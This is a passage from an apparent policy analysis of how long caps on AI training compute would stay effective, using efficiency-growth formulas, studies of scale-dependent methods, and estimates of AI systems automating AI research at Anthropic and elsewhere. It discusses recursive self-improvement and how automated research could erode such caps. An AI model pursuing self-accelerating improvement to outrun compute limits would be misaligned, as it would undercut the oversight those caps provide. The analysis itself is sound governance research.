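It is uncertain whether Anthropic's models would have met a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention. Anthropic gave only an upper bound on training compute, and a model would have had to use less than a tenth of that bound to pass. Under the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, it would have had to use less than a hundredth of the bound. That seems very unlikely for a record-setting model, given that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute in 2025 as this cap allows. Even a model that met the main limit could exceed the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, and Anthropic's figure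 does not break down compute by training stage.

The bound implies that developers would need at most a tenfold gain in efficiency over Anthropic's methods to match one of these Claude models' capabilities under a cap of 10²⁵. Under a cap of 10²⁴, they would need at most a hundredfold gain.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Let D be the compute that the forbidden capability needs with today's methods, divided by the compute that the cap allows. A legal run can reach the capability once efficiency has risen D-fold. If efficiency grows g-fold every year, that happens after t years, when gᵗ = D. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the life of the cap in years:

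t = ln D / ln g.

A capability that now needs 1,000 times the compute the cap allows would come within the cap in about 6.3 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, 3.9 years if it falls sixfold and 1.7 years if it falls sixtyfold.

| Compute needed today, as a multiple of the cap (D) | Life at 3x a year | Life at 6x a year | Life at 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
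| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 12.6 years | 7.7 years | 3.4 years |

A strict cap delays developers less than one might expect. Making it ten times stricter adds the same delay however strict it already is: 2.1 years at threefold annual gains, 1.3 years at sixfold and about seven months at sixtyfold. The first two rows of the table also apply to the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. At sixfold annual gains, developers could match those models within about 1.3 years under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and within about 2.6 years under a cap of 10²⁴.

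Uncertainty about g alone makes the forecast very imprecise. A thousandfold gain means halving the compute requirement about ten times. That could take between 20 months and 18 years, based on the interval Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give for the halving time.

D is unknown, and the thousandfold margin is only an example. If D is already below 1, the cap fails on the day it takes effect. D also depends on improvements made after pretraining, which Heim and Koessler estimate can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If a cap did not count these improvements, they would shorten the time it remains effective by 1.5 to 2.7 years, assuming threefold annual gains.

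The formula also assumes that g stays the same. If g changes, the cap lasts until the product of the yearly gains reaches D. With a margin of 1,000, three years of threefold gains use up a factor of 27 and leave a factor of about 37. If the pace then rose to sixfold, the cap would last about two more years, for a total of five instead of 6.3. Pachocki thinks an even bigger change is possible, and that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A burst of new methods that improved efficiency a hundredfold in one year would use up as much of the margin as about four years of progress at the historical rate.

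## Whether efficiency gains hold when training runs cannot grow

The headline rates of efficiency growth come from years in which training runs were growing about fourfold a year, and a cap would end that growth. A scale-dependent improvement is a method that saves more compute in a large run than in a small one. If the measured progress includes such improvements, some of it came from enlarging the runs, and that part would stop once runs reached the cap. This is the main objection to premise 3, that new methods work in runs under the cap.

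### Which inventions made training cheaper

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace past efficiency gains to particular inventions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a yearly rate of improvement that, compounded from 2012 to 2023, makes training 22,000 times as efficient, so some set of inventions should together account for that gain.

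Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. In a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, they replaced a modern component with an older one, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. No single component made training even twice as efficient. The gains also overlapped. Four changes would have given a 3.55-fold gain if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they gave only 1.33-fold. The researchers compare swapping in an older component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

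They also compared the modern transformer with the LSTM, the leading language-model design before the transformer. In these small runs, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

In the second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the size of the runs explained the missing factor. They trained transformers and LSTMs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results for each design. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. Halving that part of the loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times with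 an LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

They found one other change whose benefit depends on scale, though by calculation rather than experiment. In 2020, researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, others showed that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion, which is known as Chinchilla scaling. The two recipes perform about equally well in small runs, but Chinchilla scaling does better in large ones.

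| Change | Efficiency gain | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | Yes |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (calculated) | Yes |
| Where and how the model normalises its internal values | up to 1.87x | No |
| Rule for adjusting parameters (optimiser) | 1.67x | No |
| How the model represents word order | 1.44x | No |
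| Activation function | 1.17x | No |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05x | No |
| Mixture of experts | 2x (from other papers) | Treated as no, but disputed |

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains are about 3,360-fold after an adjustment for overlap. This is 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the earlier estimate. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might give only about a 20-fold gain, which is less than chips improved over a decade.

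The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. Nobody invents anything new during the series, so the rise comes entirely from larger runs. Developers under a cap would already have transformers, so the comparison with ordinary transformers is the relevant one for them.

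### How strong the evidence is

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the first version of the study extrapolated from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³. Over that range, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of it.

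The experiments also left out better data and post-training. Epoch AI notes that in one recent year, capabilities improved although training compute hardly grew. It thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Its best guess for overall software progress, including all of these sources, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the study may understate scale dependence. It cites one paper that found a sevenfold gain from mixture of experts at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain keeps growing with compute. Reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it for succeeding. Nobody has measured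 how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a separate group (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about past gains. They combined three methods that help at every scale and got a 3.5-fold gain in small models. Methods they classed as compute-dependent made small models worse, and this loss disappeared only as the models grew. Josephson (2025), a member of the group, attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent methods in the post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objects that researchers first developed the three largest of these advances at tiny scale.

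That objection matters a great deal for a cap, because a strongly scale-dependent method can still save compute in runs that every proposal would allow. A cap blocks only the part of the method's gain that appears above the limit. Sanderson and colleagues themselves report that the original transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match an English-to-French translation system that had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a saving of more than twentyfold. The transformer's run was about 300,000 times smaller than the lowest proposed cap.

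### Davidson's reply

Davidson, writing about whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of compute, accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of progress, but thinks the effect is small if developers measure progress often. All the numbers in his examples are invented.

In his mixture-of-experts example, the gain rises from 1.1-fold in small runs to fourfold in runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers discover the method when the largest runs take 10²² FLOP, and runs then grow a thousandfold. Anyone who now compares models with and without the method will measure a fourfold gain, but most of that gain would be missing if runs had stopped growing at the time of the discovery.

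Davidson guesses that companies compare their newest methods with fairly recent ones. The company in his other example recorded a gain of about 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2026, but its runs also tripled in size during that year. To remove the effect of larger runs, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

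The correction is small because compute had only a year to grow. If both years' methods include mixture of experts, any further growth in its advantage largely cancels out. Measuring every few months, as Davidson thinks companies do, shrinks the bias further, because compute that triples in a year grows only about 1.4-fold in four months.

The correction in this example would extend the life of a cap with a thousandfold margin from 5.7 years to 7.5, which is a useful delay, but the cap would still fail within a decade. The reply also applies only to the companies' own figures, and not to the estimates Gundlach and colleagues criticise, which compare methods across a decade of growing runs.

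Companies could settle much of this by publishing the scaling curve for their older methods and the results of their newer methods at the older scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, also argues for releasing such data. Until companies release it, Davidson's conclusion rests on a guess about how they measure efficiency gains. Two weeks before his reply, Davidson acknowledged in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow, but he counted METR's statement that it saw "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as evidence against this.

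### Caps near the largest runs and caps far below them

Davidson's calculation suits a cap close to the size of today's largest runs. Developers would keep training at about the scale where they now measure their efficiency gains, so they would lose only the gains that further growth would have added. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, many developers could keep enlarging their runs for a while and get the scale-dependent gains as they did.

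Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which gives some support to the idea that progress continues without larger runs. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more. Anthropic has also not said how much compute its earlier models used, so outsiders cannot tell how much its runs grew.

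A company that measures a 2.5-fold efficiency gain in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP has not shown that the same methods would give that gain under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, where runs are a hundred times smaller. Frequent measurement corrects for the growth of runs over time, but not for the difference in size between the company's runs and the cap. A government considering a low cap should therefore ask the company to measure the gain in runs the size of the cap. Each test run would use 1 percent of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

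There is also reason to expect fewer discoveries at that size. Forethought suggests that new methods become useful as training runs grow. Researchers have been training models of around 10²⁴ FLOP for years and have probably found many of the methods that work at that scale, but they have had less time to find those that need 10²⁶ FLOP. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than Scher and colleagues assumed with their threefold yearly rate, which would reduce the need to ban research. It also warns that the methods available at larger scales may offer greater gains than the older ones, in which case progress at a constant but very large scale could be faster than the past suggests.

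A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that low caps would still leave plenty of room for progress. gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year from this case. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so both models would be legal under the main limit of the strictest proposal. But by 2025 OpenAI had far stronger models that could produce training data for a small one, and under a lasting cap the benefit from such models would eventually run out.

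The other comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. Josephson says that the most important methods behind DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale. Yet R1's total of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only four times the lowest proposed cap, so such methods already help in training runs close to the cap.

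### Methods that suit small runs

Researchers have mostly looked for methods that keep working as training runs grow, because their employers planned larger runs and had little use for methods that helped only small models. Under a lasting cap, everyone's best model would be about the same size, so methods that work only at that size would become worth finding.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows what such a search can produce. Since 2024, contestants have raced to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set loss on eight H100 chips. They may change the architecture and the training procedure but not the data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that efficiency rose 1.6-fold a year from GPT-2 in 2019 to the record models of 2026. The first version of his group's study implied almost the same rate for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding rough estimates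 of the gains from better data and better use of it raises the speedrun figure to about 2.2-fold a year.

Almost all the savings in the contest came from performing fewer operations, so they would also help a developer under a cap on FLOP. Using the chips better contributed only a factor of about 1.1. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, does not expect some of the tricks to work in larger models, but that would not matter to a developer who is not allowed to train larger models. Progress in the contest has recently sped up, and Gundlach thinks efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before it levels off.

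The best method already depends on the compute budget in other parts of training. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compared two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network to judge how well the model is doing, and GRPO does not. The second network can be worth the compute it uses when compute is scarce, but with a large budget GRPO can match PPO using less compute. Similarly, Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps in small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The large gains from better data that Patel and Han measured in small models may therefore hold up better under a low cap than at the frontier.

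How long a low cap lasts depends heavily on which of these rates applies. A hundredfold margin would last almost ten years at 1.6-fold a year, nearly six at 2.2-fold, and just under three at fivefold, the upper end of the gpt-oss estimate. The two lower rates cover only pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run. Another gain of that size, if it worked under the cap, would shorten the ten years to about five, so a government should not count on the slowest rate.

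## What partly automated research adds to the pace

Most estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of it at the leading companies, so the old rates may be too low. How far off they are depends on two premises: that models allowed under a cap do part of AI research (premise 1), and that their work brings more efficient training methods sooner (premise 2). Companies have published plenty of evidence for premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to test, because a company can use AI throughout its research and still find new methods no faster than before.

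### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) describes the method. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic sorted the work into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot see which tasks it counted.

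Other figures measure activity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on METR's tests of public models and says these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

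For any cap that leaves existing models in use, premise 1 therefore already holds.

### Whether better training methods arrive sooner

AI systems have found some training improvements by themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an experiment in which METR had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible, and compared their results per dollar with those of people. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed gained. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little more progress after spending a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run published in July 2026, and newer models may do better.

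According to the same paper, AI will probably help most where researchers can check results with little compute, such as in speeding up inference, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Some of the easiest gains, such as rewriting a model's code to use the chips better, would not weaken a cap on operations. These gains are also limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

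AI systems are also getting better at deciding what to try. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. The 2025 Claude models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how quickly a whole company is improving its models, which none of these tests measures. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

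The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

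METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This matters because a developer under a cap could not have used more training compute.

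Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The company's public estimate was a little lower. In its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

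A serious rival explanation is that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

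This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why Anthropic has kept up the faster pace since then. The persistence alone does not show the cause, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. METR's explanation is a guess, but it deserves more weight than nostalgebraist's because METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not. A cautious government would assume that AI has already sped up the discovery of better methods considerably, while allowing that most of the measured acceleration could have another cause.

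### Tasks that AI can do and tasks that hold it back

How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of the work it can do, how much AI labour is available, and how far extra output in one part of research can make up for a shortage in another. Based on the share alone, AI that does a quarter of the research would make progress about a third faster, because people could spend all their time on the other three quarters. Tadepalli's model includes all three factors. It divides AI research into many tasks and calls the share that AI can do "capability". "Efficiency" is the research output that AI supplies per unit of inference compute on those tasks, as distinct from algorithmic efficiency, which concerns the compute needed for training.

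Let L be the labour of the human researchers, X the labour of the AI systems measured in human equivalents, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more output from some tasks makes up for less from others. Research capacity is then

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The formula applies as long as α is no larger than X/(L+X). Above that, there is too little AI labour for the automated tasks, so people go back to helping with them and capacity is L + X.

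Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. Suppose that AI can do half the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as the people do. Setting L to 1 gives

R = [0.5^1.64 × 10^−0.64 + 0.5^1.64]^−1.56 ≈ 4.3.

Research capacity is thus about 4.3 times what the people would have without AI. Adding more AI labour soon makes little difference, because it cannot do the other half of the tasks. With unlimited AI labour, capacity reaches

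L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) = 1 / 0.5^2.56 ≈ 5.9.

The same formulas give the following multiples of human-only capacity for other shares.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10x human labour | AI labour 100x human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 23 | 35 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | about 370 |

When few research tasks are automated, a company gains little from running more copies of the same model and much more from a model that can do additional tasks. Once most tasks are automated, the amount of AI labour matters a great deal.

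These figures are very sensitive to σ. If tasks could not substitute for one another (σ = 0), automating half of them would at most double capacity. At σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, the limit would be about 59 times the human-only level. He writes that nobody has estimated σ for AI research, and he takes his value from a model of how AI might automate the wider economy. The existence of a limit is therefore more certain than its size.

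### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

As research goes on, each further improvement takes more work than the last. For progress to keep speeding up with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of people, the improvements have to add research capacity faster than the problems become harder. Tadepalli shows that this takes two things at once. Let e be the yearly growth rate of efficiency, h the yearly rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and r the yearly growth rate of research effort, all in logarithmic terms. The conditions are

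e / r > 1 and h / ((1−σ) × r) > 1.

Tadepalli calls the ratio e / r the efficiency returns, which are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability returns, h / ((1−σ) × r), are the number of times the limit on research capacity doubles for the same doubling of research. If efficiency grows quickly but capability doesn't, the tasks only humans can do limit overall progress. In the opposite case, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

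He estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to the decline in the inference compute that open models need to reach a fixed score on a science exam. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency, including the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale.

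Tadepalli's estimate of the capability returns, 3.45, is well above the threshold. It relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Because his model holds compute fixed, he counts only the 46 percent of the horizon's growth that is due to better software.

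When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The figure mainly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

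Anthropic's figures on automation suggest that the capability returns may be lower than 3.45. Tadepalli's inputs imply that, with compute growing as it has, the human-only share of research shrinks by about 92 percent a year. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude does not lead fell from over 99 percent to 74 percent in six months, which is a decline of about 44 percent a year. That pace would put the capability returns at about 0.8. This figure is probably too low, because a company may go on leading tasks that its models could already lead, and the change may have been faster towards the end of the six months. But the comparison shows that the more comfortable of his two estimates may not hold either.

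*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks the same question with a simpler test: how much more productive does research have to become with each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index? A self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
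- the gain in research productivity per index point
- the number of index points that better methods add, about 6.5 for each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency, or about 7 points when efficiency triples

The productivity gain per point therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

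The observed gain appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers estimated a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's productivity, which is one input to research, so the real average was probably below 9 percent.

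But an average over that whole period can hide a recent change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project infer from METR's findings that recent index points must have added more to research than earlier ones did. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Davidson also thinks METR's report makes an explosion more likely, but says it could still go either way. Neither model settles whether an explosion will happen, and the data behind both mostly predate the acceleration that METR measured.

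### What a speed-up does to the life of a cap

Even without an explosion, a faster pace shortens the life of a cap, which is ln D / ln g years for a margin of D and a yearly efficiency gain of g. Suppose that AI makes efficiency grow s times as fast in logarithmic terms, so that ln g becomes s × ln g. The life of the cap becomes

t = ln D / (s × ln g),

which is the old life divided by s.

If AI doubles the pace of research (s = 2), sixfold yearly gains become 36-fold, and every cap lasts half as long. With a thousandfold margin, the cap would then last 1.9 years instead of 3.9. Even an s of 1.2 would shorten its life by a sixth. An explosion would shorten it further, but a steady doubling already removes half of the cap's life, so an explosion could remove at most the other half. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the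 acceleration never became self-sustaining.

METR's factor of two is for capability, which rises both when methods improve and when training runs grow. It is therefore not an estimate of s, which concerns methods alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if capability improves twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra growth. Efficiency then has to grow more than twice as fast, and Cotra puts that factor at about 2.5 to 3.

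If efficiency grows sixfold a year and training runs grow fourfold, their natural logarithms add up to 1.79 + 1.39 = 3.18. Doubling the total gives 6.36. Training runs still contribute 1.39, so efficiency must contribute 4.97, or 2.8 times as much as before. Only part of this increase is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, which corresponds to an s of about 2.2. Using METR's figure for all developers, and again attributing 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, gives an s of about 1.6. If nostalgebraist is right, s is not much above 1.

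The top of this range is hard to believe. An s of 2.8 would mean the compute needed for a given capability fell about 140-fold in a year, more than twice the highest estimate Barnett cites. Anthropic may instead have become better at the kind of well-specified task that benchmarks contain, which would raise its scores without an equal gain in overall efficiency. An s of 2 is a reasonable working assumption, but it is nearer the middle of the plausible range than the bottom.

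### How diminishing returns change the result

Dividing the life of a cap by s assumes that the faster pace lasts. But faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a fixed amount of help from AI speeds up research less and less.

In the growth equation that Tadepalli uses, when the return to research is exactly 1, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to research effort divided by the efficiency already achieved. Suppose that hiring and new chips triple research effort every year. Efficiency then also triples every year, and the ratio stays the same. If AI then doubles research effort overnight but never improves, efficiency at first grows twice as fast. Because efficiency is now growing faster than effort, the ratio falls, and growth gradually slows to threefold a year again. Methods end up about twice as efficient as they would have been without AI, a lead of seven or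 eight months.

| Pace of research | Life with a hundredfold margin | Life with a thousandfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| People alone: efficiency triples each year | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| AI doubles research effort once and never improves | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| AI keeps the pace doubled throughout (s = 2) | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

A one-off improvement in research assistants shortens the time a cap lasts by a fixed number of months, whereas a lasting doubling of the pace cuts it in half. To keep the pace doubled in this example, AI would have to multiply research effort by 2 at the start, by 6 after one year and by 18 after two. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, whose human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold progress at its new speed.

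AI's help with research seems to be increasing. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. By November, according to Cotra, staff informally estimated it at about twelvefold. Both numbers are probably inflated, but if people exaggerated to the same degree each time, the gain tripled in seven months. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to research, tripling labour multiplies research effort by the square root of 3, or about 1.7. At that rate, research effort would grow about 2.6-fold in a year, a little short of the threefold growth that a lasting doubling requires in this example. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far.

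The reports of large gains are somewhat at odds with Anthropic's figures on automation. Cotra estimates that researchers' labour now has to be about ten times as productive to explain METR's finding. In Tadepalli's model, with σ at 0.61, tenfold capacity requires AI that can do at least 59 percent of the tasks, more than twice the share that Claude leads. The reports and the figures could still both be true, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, and tasks may substitute for one another more easily than Tadepalli assumes. But the gap is a reason not to take the tenfold figure at face value.

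The speed-up could also fade if AI improves some parts of training more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of training that consists of two necessary processes, each using half the compute. If AI improves only one of them, training becomes at most twice as efficient, even if that process ends up needing no compute at all. Progress comes in a spurt, then stays slow until AI can also improve the other process.

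A cap would affect how long the speed-up lasts, because research assistants improve partly through larger training runs. Tadepalli uses an estimate that slightly more than half of the growth in the time horizon came from added compute. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves most developers room for larger runs, so the assistants would keep improving for some time, much as they do now, and an s of 2 or more could last.

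Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could legally train a better assistant than the existing models until methods had become efficient enough. If the best existing models took 10²⁶ FLOP, that would require a hundredfold gain. Until then, developers could run more copies of the old models and give them small amounts of further training, but the METR agents that stalled after a few thousand dollars suggest that more copies alone would not add much. The pace would tend to fall back towards the human rate, and the hundredfold gain would take closer to 3.6 years than to 2.1, provided that research staff and compute kept growing. After that, developers could again train better assistants than before, and research could speed up again under the same cap.

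## Whether a shortage of compute for experiments protects the cap

No one knows whether a new training method works until someone has trained a model with it. If AI assistants propose ten times as many methods but a company can test no more of them than before, most of the proposals will have to wait. This suggests a reply to the argument against caps, which is that research needs compute too, so a rule that limits compute also slows the discoveries that would weaken it. Evidence from companies behind the frontier gives this reply some support. They can copy methods that others have already proved, yet according to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

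### Limits on a run, on total operations and on hardware

The reply works only if the rule limits the compute that researchers use for experiments. Three kinds of rule differ in this respect:

- A limit on each training run, like the caps proposed so far, leaves the number of runs free.
- A limit on total operations gives a company or research group an allowance for everything it computes in a period, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month.
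- A limit on hardware sets the combined speed of the AI chips that a company or group may own and use, for example five H100s.

A limit on the compute used in each training run does not restrict most research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax are 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. If a cap stopped OpenAI's final runs and the company spent the money on other research, that research would have about 11 percent more compute.

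The cap would also make realistic tests much cheaper. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final runs in 2024. At $2 an hour for a chip as fast as an H100, running at a fifth of its full speed, that would buy about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is enough to test methods at the full size of a 10²⁶ FLOP model about 16 times a year. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a full-size test would cost a hundredth as much, so the same budget would cover about 1,600.

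OpenAI has already chosen to combine a smaller final run with more research. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A per-run cap forbids experiments larger than the cap, but a method that works only above the cap is useless to a developer who must stay below it. The main loss to research is the stronger assistants and better training data that larger models would have provided.

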